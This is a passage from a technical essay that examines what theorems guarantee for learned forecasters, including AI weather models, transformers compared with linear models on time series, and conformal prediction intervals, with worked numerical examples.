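gap after time t ≤ (δ/L) × (e^(Lt) − 1).

The leading Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which tiny gaps between trajectories grow, is about 0.9 for the Lorenz system. With 0.9 in place of L and δ = 0.0001, the gap reaches 1 after about 10 time units. A little over three units later it is about 20, and it soon stops growing because the attractor is not much larger than that. A model ten times as accurate has a horizon only 2.6 time units longer, since the horizon depends on the logarithm of the accuracy.

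This calculation gives an estimate, not a guarantee, because 0.9 is an average stretching rate. The theorem requires L to be at least as large as the fastest stretching rate anywhere. For the Lorenz system, that is at least 30, the rate at the origin. With L = 30, the guaranteed bound on the gap reaches 1 after only 0.4 time units.

### Equations with learned coefficients

Chakraborty, Wang and Ramazi (2026), in *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning*, apply this bound to models that combine equations with machine learning. Their method fits an equation for the rate of change, using a few terms from a library of products and powers of the measured variables. Some of the coefficients may vary over time, and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicts these from the weather. In the bound,

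δ = error of the best equation the library can express + B × error of the predicted coefficients,

where B limits the size of the library terms.

They describe this as a standard result and add two refinements. If the real system has exactly the learned form and the constant coefficients are exactly right, only errors in the varying coefficients count. If the real coefficients vary over time, the best model with varying coefficients has a smaller upper bound on its error than the best model with constant ones, but a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

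Chakraborty and colleagues do not calculate the bound for any dataset. For the epidemic they simulated, L is at least about 0.25 per day, so over a 30-day forecast the formula multiplies δ by at least 7,000. Yet with a steady transmission rate, small errors near this epidemic's equilibrium die out because the system returns there by itself. The bound does not reflect this because L measures how much the rates of change differ between two states, not whether the difference drives the states apart or together.

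In tests, varying coefficients reduced the average forecast error from about 14% to 10% for the epidemic and from 24.5% to 12% for methane over oil-sands ponds. They did not help with a simulated predator–prey system whose true coefficients are constant. The abstract reports errors below 6% for forecasts up to a month ahead, but this figure matches only the runs with the settings that did best on the test data. With settings chosen beforehand, errors were between 3% and 12%.

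### Low test error, wrong long-run behaviour

Chaos prevents accurate forecasts of a system's state far ahead, but a model might still correctly predict the system's averages, typical ranges and frequency of extremes. Edward Lorenz called such long-run statistics the system's climate, as opposed to its weather.

A model that accurately predicts one step ahead can still get a system's long-run statistics wrong. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks to imitate the Lorenz system from 10,000 points along a trajectory, 0.01 time units apart. One network had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points, but when run for a long time, it followed a path unlike almost any real trajectory, and its average state was off by 15 units.

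The learned model's leading Lyapunov exponent was about right, so checking how quickly its forecasts went wrong would not have exposed the problem. The error was in the negative exponent, which is about −14.5 in the real system and describes how strongly the system pulls stray states back to the attractor.

Park and colleagues then added a second term to the training loss, the squared difference between the Jacobians of the learned and real one-step maps. A map's Jacobian is the table of its derivatives, which shows how much each output changes with each input.

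| Network | Training loss | Distance between learned and real distribution | Error in the Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | values only | 18.97 | 9.70 |
| Fully connected | values and derivatives | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Residual | values only | 1.36 | 10.85 |
| Residual | values and derivatives | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fourier | values only | 10.54 | 22.16 |
| Fourier | values and derivatives | 1.31 | 0.05 |

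The distance is roughly how far, on average, the points of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Training on derivatives reduced both errors for every network. Architecture also mattered, since the residual network trained on values alone matched the real distribution about as well as the Fourier network trained on derivatives.

A model can fit a function's values closely and still get its slopes wrong. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. The slopes determine whether nearby states separate or come together.

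The true Jacobian is easy to compute for the Lorenz equations, but not for the weather. A global grid at 0.25-degree spacing has about a million points, so the Jacobian for a single variable would have about a trillion entries. Ko (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, instead trains the model to spread and squeeze small groups of neighbouring states as the real system does. This made the model's Jacobians much more accurate, and its long-run statistics were about as good as those of the best existing methods.

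### Shadowing

A learned model's long run can be a bad forecast and still be realistic. For example, the rule "double the number and drop the whole part" turns 0.3 into 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Suppose a learned version adds 0.001 at every step. If both start from 0.3, after nine steps they differ by about half the range of possible values. But the learned run from 0.3 stays exactly 0.001 away from the real run that starts from 0.301 (counting 0 and 1 as the same point). Mathematicians say the real run shadows the learned one.

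The shadowing run may be unusual, though. A computer that stores numbers in binary can carry out the doubling rule without rounding, because each doubling shifts the digits and drops the first. After about 50 steps no digits are left, and the run stays at 0 forever. This is an exact run of the rule, but its long-run average is 0, while almost every starting point gives 0.5.

Shadowing holds for uniformly hyperbolic systems, an idealised class in which every direction clearly stretches or shrinks. Park and colleagues use it to prove that if a learned model is close to the real system in both value and derivative at every step of the model's own run, some real trajectory stays close to that run throughout. If that trajectory is also typical, meaning its statistics are close to the system's usual ones, then the model's statistics are close to them too.

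The result depends heavily on its assumptions. A low average error on test data does not guarantee a low error at the states the model reaches by itself. Assuming that the shadowing trajectory is typical also comes close to assuming the conclusion. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they need this assumption and that most of the systems they tested are not uniformly hyperbolic.

Still, the theory correctly predicts one failure. For a simple map whose shadowing trajectories are known to be atypical, networks trained on derivatives fitted the derivatives well but got the long-run statistics wrong.

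Louw and Ortega (2025), in *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems*, bound the error in forecasting how a distribution of starting states evolves. If the system is mixing, this distribution converges to a single long-run distribution. If the system is also structurally stable, any model close enough to it in values and derivatives behaves like a slightly deformed copy of it, and so has a similar long-run distribution. The true and forecast distributions therefore end up close and stay close. Without such assumptions, the bound grows exponentially with time, as it does for single trajectories.

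This theorem doesn't specify how accurate the model has to be. It also doesn't cover the Lorenz system, which isn't structurally stable, although the forecast distributions for it stayed accurate in Louw and Ortega's experiments.

### AI weather models that run for years

AI weather models forecast up to about 15 days ahead, usually in six-hour steps. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight of them for two simulated years, or 2,920 steps. The table shows how long each model's near-ground temperatures stayed realistic. A blow-up means the highest or lowest value anywhere on Earth starts to grow exponentially.

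| Model | Days until blow-up | Days until the seasons are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | over 730 | over 730 |
| SFNO | over 730 | over 730 |
| DLESyM | over 730 | over 730 |
| Pangu-Weather | over 730 | 126 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 |

Pangu-Weather never became unstable but settled into a state that no longer changed, probably because it does not receive the date as an input. The date strongly affects models that do receive it. When Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS January weather with a June date, both models' forecasts moved to June conditions within days.

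One-step accuracy was a poor guide to long-run behaviour, as with the Lorenz networks. Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of Aurora and SFNO without their long skip connections, which carry information past the middle layers. One-step error rose by only about 11% for Aurora and 5% for SFNO, but Aurora stopped reproducing the seasonal cycle after 8 days and SFNO after 78.

Training the small Aurora to predict the change in the weather, instead of the weather itself, made it blow up after 72 days. The same training method improved SFNO, so it is hard to draw a general design rule from these tests. *Exploring Design Choices for Autoregressive Deep Learning Climate Models* (2025) found settings that kept much coarser models stable for ten years, but noted that the principles behind stability remain unclear.

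The stable models do less well on extremes. In ten-year runs, Aurora and DLESyM underestimated the intensity of hot events, and no model consistently matched how often extremes occur in the observed record.

A trained model can also be stabilised without retraining. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies FourCastNet 3, a newer model than the one in the table. In the real atmosphere, the temperature and humidity of a layer of air determine its thickness, but the model predicts all three without any constraint linking them. In each of 20 runs that started in 2021, the mismatch among the three exceeded a threshold based on past weather at least 58 days before the run failed.

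Their correction does nothing until the mismatch reaches that threshold. After that, it moves the layers slightly back towards balance at every step and limits the wind high above the tropics and the temperature near the ground. All 40 corrected runs lasted two years, while all 40 uncorrected ones failed. Five more corrected runs lasted 50 years. The two-year runs were on average 0.14 °C too cold when started in 2021 and 0.44 °C too cold when started in 2023. The method did not stabilise FuXi.

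No proof covers any of these weather models, because nobody has shown that the atmosphere is uniformly hyperbolic or structurally stable, or that a weather model's derivatives are close enough to the real ones. The only available guarantee comes from counting successful runs, as with a test set. The 2021 runs helped to shape the correction, so only the 20 runs from 2023 are a fair test. If those runs were independent, their 20 successes would give 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of such runs fail within two years. They all began in the same year, so the evidence is weaker than that.

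### Models that cannot blow up

Some researchers build stability into the model so that they can prove it. Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, add a last layer that limits the "energy" of each prediction, a weighted squared distance from a learned centre:

energy of the next state ≤ α × (energy of the current state or c, whichever is larger),

with α just below 1. If the network proposes a state with too much energy, the layer pulls it back towards the centre. Every run therefore enters the region with energy at most c and stays there, whatever the network has learned. They tested the layer on equations for turbulent flow and similar chaotic systems, but not on weather.

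Massy, Shamekh and colleagues (2026), in *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems*, take a similar approach to models that draw the next state at random. They note that the usual remedies for unstable long runs have no formal guarantee. Their network can add only a limited amount of energy per step and must lose a fixed share of its current energy. With their usual setting, the expected energy after a step is at most a constant plus 37% of the current energy. They prove that the model then approaches the same long-run distribution from any starting state, even under a steady external force.

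Neither theorem shows that the model's climate is correct. A network that always predicted the same state would satisfy the energy limit, much as Pangu-Weather avoided blowing up by losing the seasonal cycle. In tests on a simplified model of the atmosphere, the random model did reproduce the true statistics and their response to a perturbation, but the theorems don't guarantee this.

A learned model's response to changed conditions matters most for climate change. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models that simulated 1979 to 2024 from observed sea temperatures, after training on data up to about 2014. Most had smaller average biases than a conventional climate model, but some underestimated the warming. With seas 2 or 4 °C warmer than observed, their predictions diverged from one another. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*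 (2026) therefore treats a good simulation of the past as necessary but not sufficient. The theorems on long-run statistics don't guarantee accuracy in a changed climate, because they assume that the system behind the training data keeps following the same rules.

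## Attention against linear models: a theorem used to choose an architecture

Theory can help a designer choose between two architectures even when it gives no useful estimate of either one's error. In time series forecasting, the longest-running dispute of this kind is between transformers and linear models. Transformers use attention, which compares the newest item in the input with each earlier item and adds up the earlier items, weighted by similarity. A linear model forecasts by adding up past values with fixed weights.

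### One-layer models on the standard benchmarks

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers designed several elaborate transformers for long forecasts of electricity use, traffic and similar data. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five of them with linear models on nine public datasets. Their basic linear model has one weight for each pair of past and future steps. One variant, NLinear, subtracts the last observed value before forecasting and adds it back afterwards. Another, DLinear, handles a smoothed trend separately.

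The linear models had lower errors than the strongest transformer, FEDformer, at every forecast length, often by 20–50%. The table gives mean squared errors for forecasts 96 steps long.

| Dataset | Best linear model | FEDformer | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |
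| Power-grid equipment (ETTh1) | 0.374 | 0.376 | 1.295 |

For 720-step forecasts, DLinear has about 140,000 weights, and a plain transformer has 13.6 million.

Zeng and colleagues suspected that attention loses track of order, because it computes a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Transformers add position information to compensate. When the team shuffled the input values, the linear model's error on exchange rates rose by 27%, while the transformers' errors hardly changed. On ETTh1, which has clearer cycles, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73%, so FEDformer does use order there.

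The linear models were given 336 past steps and the transformers only 96, because longer inputs did not help the transformers. When the plain linear model also gets 96 steps, its error on ETTh1 is 0.400, worse than FEDformer's 0.376. On exchange rates its error is still much lower, at 0.084 against 0.148. Part of the linear models' advantage therefore came from their ability to use a longer history.

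The benchmarks also suit linear models. If a series repeats every 24 hours, a linear model can forecast it by copying the value from 24 hours earlier. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) finds that linear models handle periodic data well but struggle with aperiodic signals and with datasets whose series have different periods. One set of weights can still cover two periods, say 24 and 25 steps, by adding the values from 24 and 25 steps back and subtracting the one from 49 steps back, but the forecast then includes the noise of three past values instead of one.

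### Attention on an autoregressive series, by hand

Three years later, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, offered a mathematical explanation. They assume an autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed weighted sum of the last p values plus fresh noise. They also leave out attention's softmax, which turns similarities into positive weights that sum to 1.

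The smallest case has p = 1. If the earlier series with correlation 0.8 is scaled to have variance 1, the best forecast is 0.8 times the last value. Its mean squared error is 0.36, the variance of the noise.

An attention layer can measure the similarity between the latest value x_n and an earlier value x_i by multiplying them. It then adds up the values that came next, x_(i+1), with these products as weights:

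forecast = α × (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x_(n−1)x_n)/n × x_n.

The average product of neighbours tends to 0.8 as the context grows, so with α = 1 the layer approaches the best forecast. In a short context the average is unreliable. The contexts 1, 2, 1, 1 and −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 both end in 1, so the best forecast for each is 0.8. But the average is 5/4 in the first and 0.125 in the second, and the layer forecasts those values instead.

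With the best α, this layer's error exceeds the minimum of 0.36 by 0.074 (20%) for a context of 100 values and by 0.0086 (2.4%) for 1,000 values.

The layer can do better by using other averages. The steadiest is the average over the context of the squared noise, (x_(i+1) − 0.8x_i)², which has a true mean of 0.36. Dividing this average by 0.36 gives a number close to 1, and the layer can multiply 0.8 times the last value by that number. The excess error is then 0.64 × 2/(n + 3), or 0.012 for 100 values, and for long contexts no other setting of the layer improves on this by much. Some error remains because the layer has to multiply by an average of noisy data, whereas the linear model uses the constant 0.8 directly.

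### The theorem and its proof

Zhou and colleagues prove that this happens for every stable autoregressive series. For any context length n, the best one-layer model of their kind has an error of at least

noise variance + ρᵀΔ_nρ,

where ρ lists the p true coefficients and Δ_n is a matrix that makes the second term positive. The best linear predictor reaches the noise variance exactly.

The proof first shows that the layer's forecast is a weighted sum of products, each a context average multiplied by one of the last p values. Finding the best weights is then an ordinary regression on these products. Δ_n measures the part of the last p values that no such regression can reproduce. To prove that some part always remains, Zhou and colleagues suppose that some combination of the products and the values has no randomness. Nothing earlier can cancel the newest noise term in this combination, so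 that term's coefficients must be zero. Repeating the argument for each earlier noise term shows that every coefficient is zero.

As n grows, the averages converge to constants and the products become multiples of the last p values, so the gap goes to zero. Zhou and colleagues show that the gap shrinks like 1/n for Gaussian noise. The squared-noise trick works for any p and adds about 2/n of the predictable part of the variance.

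Extra layers cannot raise the minimum error, and under a further condition they lower it. Zhou and colleagues prove that a deeper network's error never falls below the linear predictor's, but they do not prove that it stays strictly above it. In their experiments on simulated series, longer contexts and up to five layers brought attention closer to ordinary regression, but attention did not outperform it. The simulated data came from a linear process, so no forecaster could have beaten regression by more than chance.

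### Feeding forecasts back

For longer horizons, Zhou and colleagues let the model use its own forecasts as inputs, and compare this to the chain-of-thought reasoning of language models. In the example above, the best forecast h steps ahead is 0.8^h times the last value, so it shrinks towards the mean of zero. Its error is 1 − 0.64^h, which is 0.36 after one step, 0.89 after five and 0.99 after ten.

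They call this a collapse and count it as a weakness of chain-of-thought forecasting. But they also prove that feeding back the best one-step forecast gives the best possible forecast at every horizon. The forecasts approach the mean because the last observation is less and less informative about the future, and any other forecast would have a larger error. Their theorem that attention does no better than this at any horizon holds for every function of the past, not just attention. The one-step gap is specific to attention, and it usually makes attention reach any given error level at a slightly shorter horizon.

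### Assumptions that real forecasters break

The gap depends on how the simplified model produces its forecast. The forecast slot starts at zero, and only attention writes to it. Real transformers usually have skip connections that carry the latest values past attention to a final linear layer. With such a path, the simplified model could turn attention off and copy the linear predictor exactly, and the gap would be zero. Real transformers also contain fully connected layers, which Zhou and colleagues leave out and suspect contribute much of the accuracy on time series. They tested softmax attention only by experiment, and it came slightly closer to the regression than the simplified version did.

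A larger restriction is that both models are tuned to a single known process. Suppose a forecaster is given two kinds of series equally often, one with coefficient 0.8 and one with −0.8. The best fixed weight on the last value is then zero, which gives an error of 1. A linear model that also uses older values can put a weight of 0.64 on the value two steps before the target, since 0.8 and −0.8 have the same square, and its error is 0.59. The attention layer estimates the sign from the average product of neighbouring values, and with 100 values of context its error is 0.43. A regression fitted separately to each series has the lowest error, about 0.36.

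Attention can beat any single linear model when the series differ. This is the case for a pretrained forecaster, which learns from a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further training. Refitting a regression to the new series is still a strong alternative if that series is linear and long enough.

### Pretrained forecasters on public benchmarks

The usual test for pretrained forecasters is GIFT-Eval, which *t₀* (2026) describes as 97 forecasting tasks from 23 datasets in seven domains. *Time Series as Language* (2026) lists results for each task, including results for simple methods. The table shows four tasks built from measurements of computer servers. Each number is a method's percentage error divided by that of the seasonal naive rule, which repeats the value from one season earlier. Lower numbers are better. DLinear and PatchTST learn from each dataset separately.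 PatchTST is a transformer that reads a series in short segments called patches. Chronos-2 is a pretrained transformer, and TiRex is a pretrained recurrent network without attention.

| Task | Repeating the last value | DLinear | PatchTST | Chronos-2 | TiRex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes, short | 0.410 | 0.457 | 0.364 | 0.336 | 0.298 |
| Every 5 minutes, medium | 0.714 | 0.827 | 0.548 | 0.598 | 0.741 |
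| Every 5 minutes, long | 0.278 | 1.343 | 0.410 | 0.585 | 0.716 |
| Hourly, short | 1.199 | 1.169 | 0.682 | 0.670 | 0.974 |

Both transformers beat DLinear on all four tasks, Chronos-2 by 26–56%. On the long task, however, repeating the last value beat both transformers. Four tasks from one source cannot settle whether transformers are better than linear models in general, but they show that the 2022 ranking does not always hold.

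Newer results favour the pretrained models over simple rules. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven pretrained forecasters against four simple rules, including the seasonal naive rule and a straight-line trend. It strengthened features such as trends, cycles and links between series in real benchmark data, and compared the models on eight of them. TimesFM 3.0, a pretrained transformer, had the lowest error on at least five of the eight in each of four test suites. However, a straight-line trend is a weaker baseline than a trained linear model.

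Leaderboard scores also need caution. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined the top five pretrained models on GIFT-Eval as of 9 April 2026. Only Chronos-2, in first place, and TTM-R3-PT, in fifth, were both open to fine-tuning and trained without test data. Even these two were trained on part of the benchmark's training data, which shares properties with the test data. A linear model fitted to a single dataset uses no outside data, but it is normally trained on all of that dataset's training portion.

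### One architecture for every domain?

In their position paper of February 2026, Ma and colleagues argue that no single architecture can be best in every domain and that researchers should stop looking for one. Weather depends on terrain and air pressure, and share prices depend on news and order books, but a general model that uses only the numbers in a series leaves this information out. They note that the winners of two large trading competitions combined engineered features with standard components, such as decision trees and small networks, and that none of the published specialist models they list builds on recent general forecasting architectures. They also cite a study in which nearly any of eight general architectures could be the best on average, depending on the experimental settings.

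Their theoretical argument relies on the Kuznetsov–Mohri bound. They treat its 1/√T term as a minimum error, although it is part of an upper bound on the error. The bound also includes the Rademacher complexity of the model class, which depends on the architecture, but their proof sketch covers only the 1/√T term. Even if 1/√T were a minimum, it would apply to specialised models too. Ma and colleagues reply that specialised models can make up for scarce data with knowledge of their field, such as the physics of a power grid. That is a sensible argument for specialised models, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

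The time span of one series also doesn't limit what a model can learn from many. If every pair among N sensors has correlation c, the variance of their average is c + (1 − c)/N times that of one sensor. With c = 0.5, a thousand sensors cut the variance by only about half, as Ma and colleagues would expect. For unrelated series c is 0, and the variance falls to a thousandth. The formula doesn't show whether a model can learn anything useful about one series from unrelated ones, and Ma and colleagues think unrelated series may even do harm, because different domains follow different rules.

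Evidence on whether larger forecasting models are more accurate is mixed. *Scale-Aware Pretraining of Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that its forecaster became clearly more accurate as it grew, on five datasets absent from its training data, while the earlier models Time-MoE and Moirai levelled off or got worse. The paper on the forecaster Toto 2.0, cited in *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), is subtitled "Time series forecasting enters the scaling era". Ma and colleagues expect larger models to overfit, because each domain's history grows only as fast as time passes.

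Their practical advice is better supported than their bound. They suggest systems that choose a suitable model for each series, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* found that choosing by the features of the data gave better forecasts than picking the overall leader. But it chose only among general pretrained models, so the result doesn't show that specialised ones are needed. Ma and colleagues' list of specialist models also includes Pangu-Weather, a transformer, so some specialists have kept attention and added what they know about their field.

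### A stability bound for time-series foundation models

Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *The Language of Time*, defend the general approach. They ask why a model pretrained on energy data, say, should work on climate data, and answer that all series share a vocabulary of short shapes, such as a steady fall or a sudden peak. Their theory includes a generalisation bound for a series cut into n patches. With probability at least 1 − δ,

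true error − training error ≤ 2ε + sqrt( 2σ²(1 + 4B) ln(2/δ) / n ).

Here ε, the measure of uniform stability, is the most that the loss on any example can change when one training example changes. The variance of the loss is at most σ², and B is the sum of the patches' mixing coefficients.

Xie and colleagues give no value for ε and do not calculate the bound for any model. The second term is easy to estimate. Cutting 18,000 values of a series with correlation 0.8 into patches of 16 gives 1,125 patches, with B about 0.8. For a loss between 0 and 1, the second term is then at most 0.084 at 95% confidence. The rest of the bound depends on ε, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had concluded that ordinary deep networks lack uniform stability.

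The proof also has a gap, because it applies an inequality for a fixed model to the losses of a model trained on the same data. The textbook proof for independent examples accounts for this dependence with an extra term of 4ε × sqrt( n ln(1/δ) / 2 ), which is 164ε for 1,125 patches. With that term, the bound would be informative only if ε were below about 0.006, whereas the published formula allows values up to 0.46.

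Even a correct version would not address transfer, because it compares training error with error on new data from the same source. Xie and colleagues tested a different part of their theory in their experiments. They grouped 38,000 patches by shape and found that a few shapes are common and most are rare, like words in a language. One of their analyses gives an exponent close to 1, the typical value for word frequencies, and another gives 0.42 to 0.55.

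### Using such theorems in design

The theorem by Zhou and colleagues rules out one design, a single attention layer whose forecast has no direct path from the latest values. However well it is trained, such a layer will forecast autoregressive data less accurately than linear regression. Adding the path is an easy fix. The paper also concludes more broadly that attention cannot beat a linear model on such data. Most of that conclusion follows from the choice of data, because the best predictor for autoregressive data is linear and no architecture can beat it.

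The theorem does not adequately explain what Zeng and colleagues observed. In the example with coefficient 0.8 and 96 past values, the best attention layer is only about 3.6% worse than the linear predictor, far less than the 20–50% gap on many benchmarks. The theorem also implies that the gap should narrow with a longer context, but Zeng and colleagues found that it widened, because the linear models improved with more history and the transformers did not. Overfitting is a more likely cause, and the theorem leaves it out by comparing the best possible weights for each model.

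A theorem is most useful to a designer when it predicts something nobody has measured yet, as wide-network theory did with its rules for tuning learning rates. The autoregressive analysis could also do this. It implies that a direct linear path should help most when the context is short and the series is highly predictable, because the gap is about 2/n of the predictable variance. A designer could test this by training the same small transformer with and without the path at several context lengths.

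## Prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage around any forecaster

Most theorems so far bound a forecaster's average error or help to choose its design. A traffic planner who reads a forecast of 600 vehicles for the next hour also wants to know how far off that number could be. Conformal prediction methods put an interval around each forecast without changing the network, using only its errors on data outside the training set. Their guarantee is about coverage, which is how often the intervals contain the true value.

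### The split method with 99 past errors

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a coverage target of 90%:

1. Train the network on part of the data and freeze it.
2. Take 99 other examples, the calibration set. Let the network forecast each one and record the absolute error.
3. Sort the 99 errors and pick the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 42 vehicles.
4. For a new hour, add 42 to the forecast and subtract 42 from it. A forecast of 600 gives an interval from 558 to 642.

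With n calibration errors and a tolerated miss rate α, the rank to pick is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If this rank exceeds n, no calibration error is large enough and the interval must be infinite. A finite interval therefore needs at least 9 calibration errors for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target.

The proof assumes that the examples are exchangeable, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution (*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, 2023). Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Because the network was frozen before it was run on the 99 calibration examples and the new one, the 100 errors are exchangeable too.

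The 100 errors are equally likely to fall in any order, so the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval misses the true value only if the new error is larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. Its rank is then 91 or higher, which has a probability of 10 in 100. The interval therefore contains the true value with a probability of 90%, or slightly more if errors can tie.

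As with the test-set bound, the proof uses no property of the network. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) points out that the guarantee holds even when the model is misspecified, meaning it cannot represent the true relationship.

### What the 90% leaves open

Even a useless forecaster gets a valid interval, because accuracy affects the interval's width but not its coverage. If a network always forecasts zero vehicles, its errors are the traffic counts themselves, and the interval extends up to the 90th smallest count in the calibration set. This interval covers 90% of hours but is too wide to help the planner much.

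The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, as Gerchinovitz and colleagues note. For the planner's particular set of 99 errors, the long-run coverage of ±42 is a fixed number that may be a little above or below 90%. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of this coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points with 99 errors and about 1 point with 999.

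More seriously, the 90% coverage is an average over situations. If the intervals never miss outside the four rush hours but miss 60% of the time during them, the overall miss rate is 4 × 0.6 / 24 = 10%, as promised, but the intervals are unreliable when the planner most needs them. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) warns of the same problem for particular delivery hours and price levels in the British electricity market.

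*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) recalls the known result that, without assumptions about the data, only the trivial interval, which contains every possible value, guarantees coverage in each individual situation. An exact combination of inputs usually occurs just once, so there are no past errors from which to estimate the uncertainty there. Coverage is easier to guarantee for broad groups. The planner can calibrate rush hours on past rush-hour errors alone, and the theorem then applies to them separately.

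The basic method also gives every interval the same width, whatever the hour. A common remedy is to train the network to predict a lower and an upper limit instead of one value. The calibration error is then the distance by which the truth falls outside those limits, or negative if it falls inside. The chosen error moves both limits outwards if it is positive and inwards if it is negative. The coverage proof stays the same, but the width can now vary with the network's estimate of how hard each hour is to predict.

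### Why time series break the proof

The coverage proof for split conformal prediction requires the forecast errors to be exchangeable, but the series itself can depend on order, as hourly traffic does with its rush hours. For the autoregressive series with correlation 0.8, the best one-step forecaster has independent errors, so the guarantee holds. Real forecasters miss some of the pattern, which leaves their errors correlated over time and breaks exchangeability.

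Drift reduces coverage the most. For example, if forecast errors are normally distributed and a new bridge doubles their typical size, an interval that covered 90% of the old errors will cover only 59% of the new ones until someone recalibrates it.

Dependence without drift is much less harmful. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, study a frozen network that uses the last L values of a stationary series as inputs. With n calibration points, and for any gap k, they prove that

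coverage ≥ 1 − α − ( (k + L) / (n − L + 1) + 2β(k) ),

where β(k) is the mixing coefficient from the blocking argument. If β(k) is 0.8^k and the network reads 32 past values, 1,000 calibration points guarantee a coverage of at least 83% for a 90% target, and 18,000 points guarantee 89.6%. Blocking, by contrast, left only 230 of 18,000 windows of this series usable.

The loss is small because the proof removes only k of the n errors, which makes the new error and an older one nearly interchangeable and hardly moves the cut-off. Barber and Pananjady also construct series that lose a comparable amount of coverage, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor. However, the bound depends on a mixing rate that nobody knows for real traffic, and it assumes stationarity, which the new bridge violates.

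### Adjusting the interval after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumptions about the data altogether. Their method keeps a working miss rate α_t and changes it after each step:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ (α − err_t).

α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and err_t is 1 if the interval at step t missed and 0 if it did not. The next interval uses the calibration errors as before, but with the working rate α_(t+1) in place of α, so a lower working rate gives a wider interval. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so the changes balance at one miss for every nine hits.

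The proof takes two steps. First, the working rate cannot wander off. If it drops below 0, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Second, adding up all the updates over T steps gives

α_(T+1) − α₁ = γ × (Tα − number of misses).

The left side is limited, so the number of misses has to stay near Tα:

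|share of misses − α| ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γT).

With α and α₁ both 0.1, γ = 0.005 and T = 10,000, the right side is 0.905/50, or about 0.018. Over 10,000 hours, about 14 months, the intervals will therefore contain the truth between 88.2% and 91.8% of the time, however the traffic behaves and however often bridges open. The bound is 0.18 after 1,000 hours and 1.8 after 100 hours. The last value is uninformative because coverage always lies between 0 and 1.

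A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the interval widths less stable. With γ = 0.05, the deviation after 10,000 steps is at most 0.002, but three misses in a row from the starting rate make the next interval infinite, compared with 23 misses in a row at γ = 0.005.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The intervals can miss for a month after a shock and still satisfy the bound if other months make up for it. Even without a forecaster, repeatedly giving nine intervals that contain every number and then one empty interval achieves exactly 90% coverage.

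In practice the method performs better than that. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of 12 stocks and tracked coverage over two-year stretches. For the four stocks where a fixed miss rate clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis, the coverage of the adaptive intervals differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain.

### Coverage and width on electricity data

Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, put split conformal intervals around several forecasters of load on the Texas power grid. The table shows day-ahead forecasts with a 90% coverage target and 93 days of past data. The first column of numbers is each forecaster's error divided by the error from repeating the last value.

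| Forecaster | Relative error | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained) | 0.362 | 91.3% | 3,953 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.398 | 90.0% | 4,258 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.659 | 89.0% | 5,655 |
| Lag-Llama (small, pretrained) | 0.895 | 88.7% | 7,205 |
| Repeating the last value | 1.000 | 87.9% | 15,160 |
| Repeating the previous day | 1.338 | 79.2% | 6,742 |

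Except in the last row, the results match the theory's predictions, with similar coverage everywhere and intervals that widen as the forecaster gets worse. Pretrained models have a further advantage because nearly all the data can be used for calibration.

With a full year of past data, Chronos-Bolt's coverage fell to 86.3%, and a newer TimesFM's coverage was only 82.8% for forecasts a week ahead. Achour and colleagues attribute this to the lack of exchangeability. That is plausible, but each figure comes from only 20 test periods, and errors within a period tend to be correlated, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

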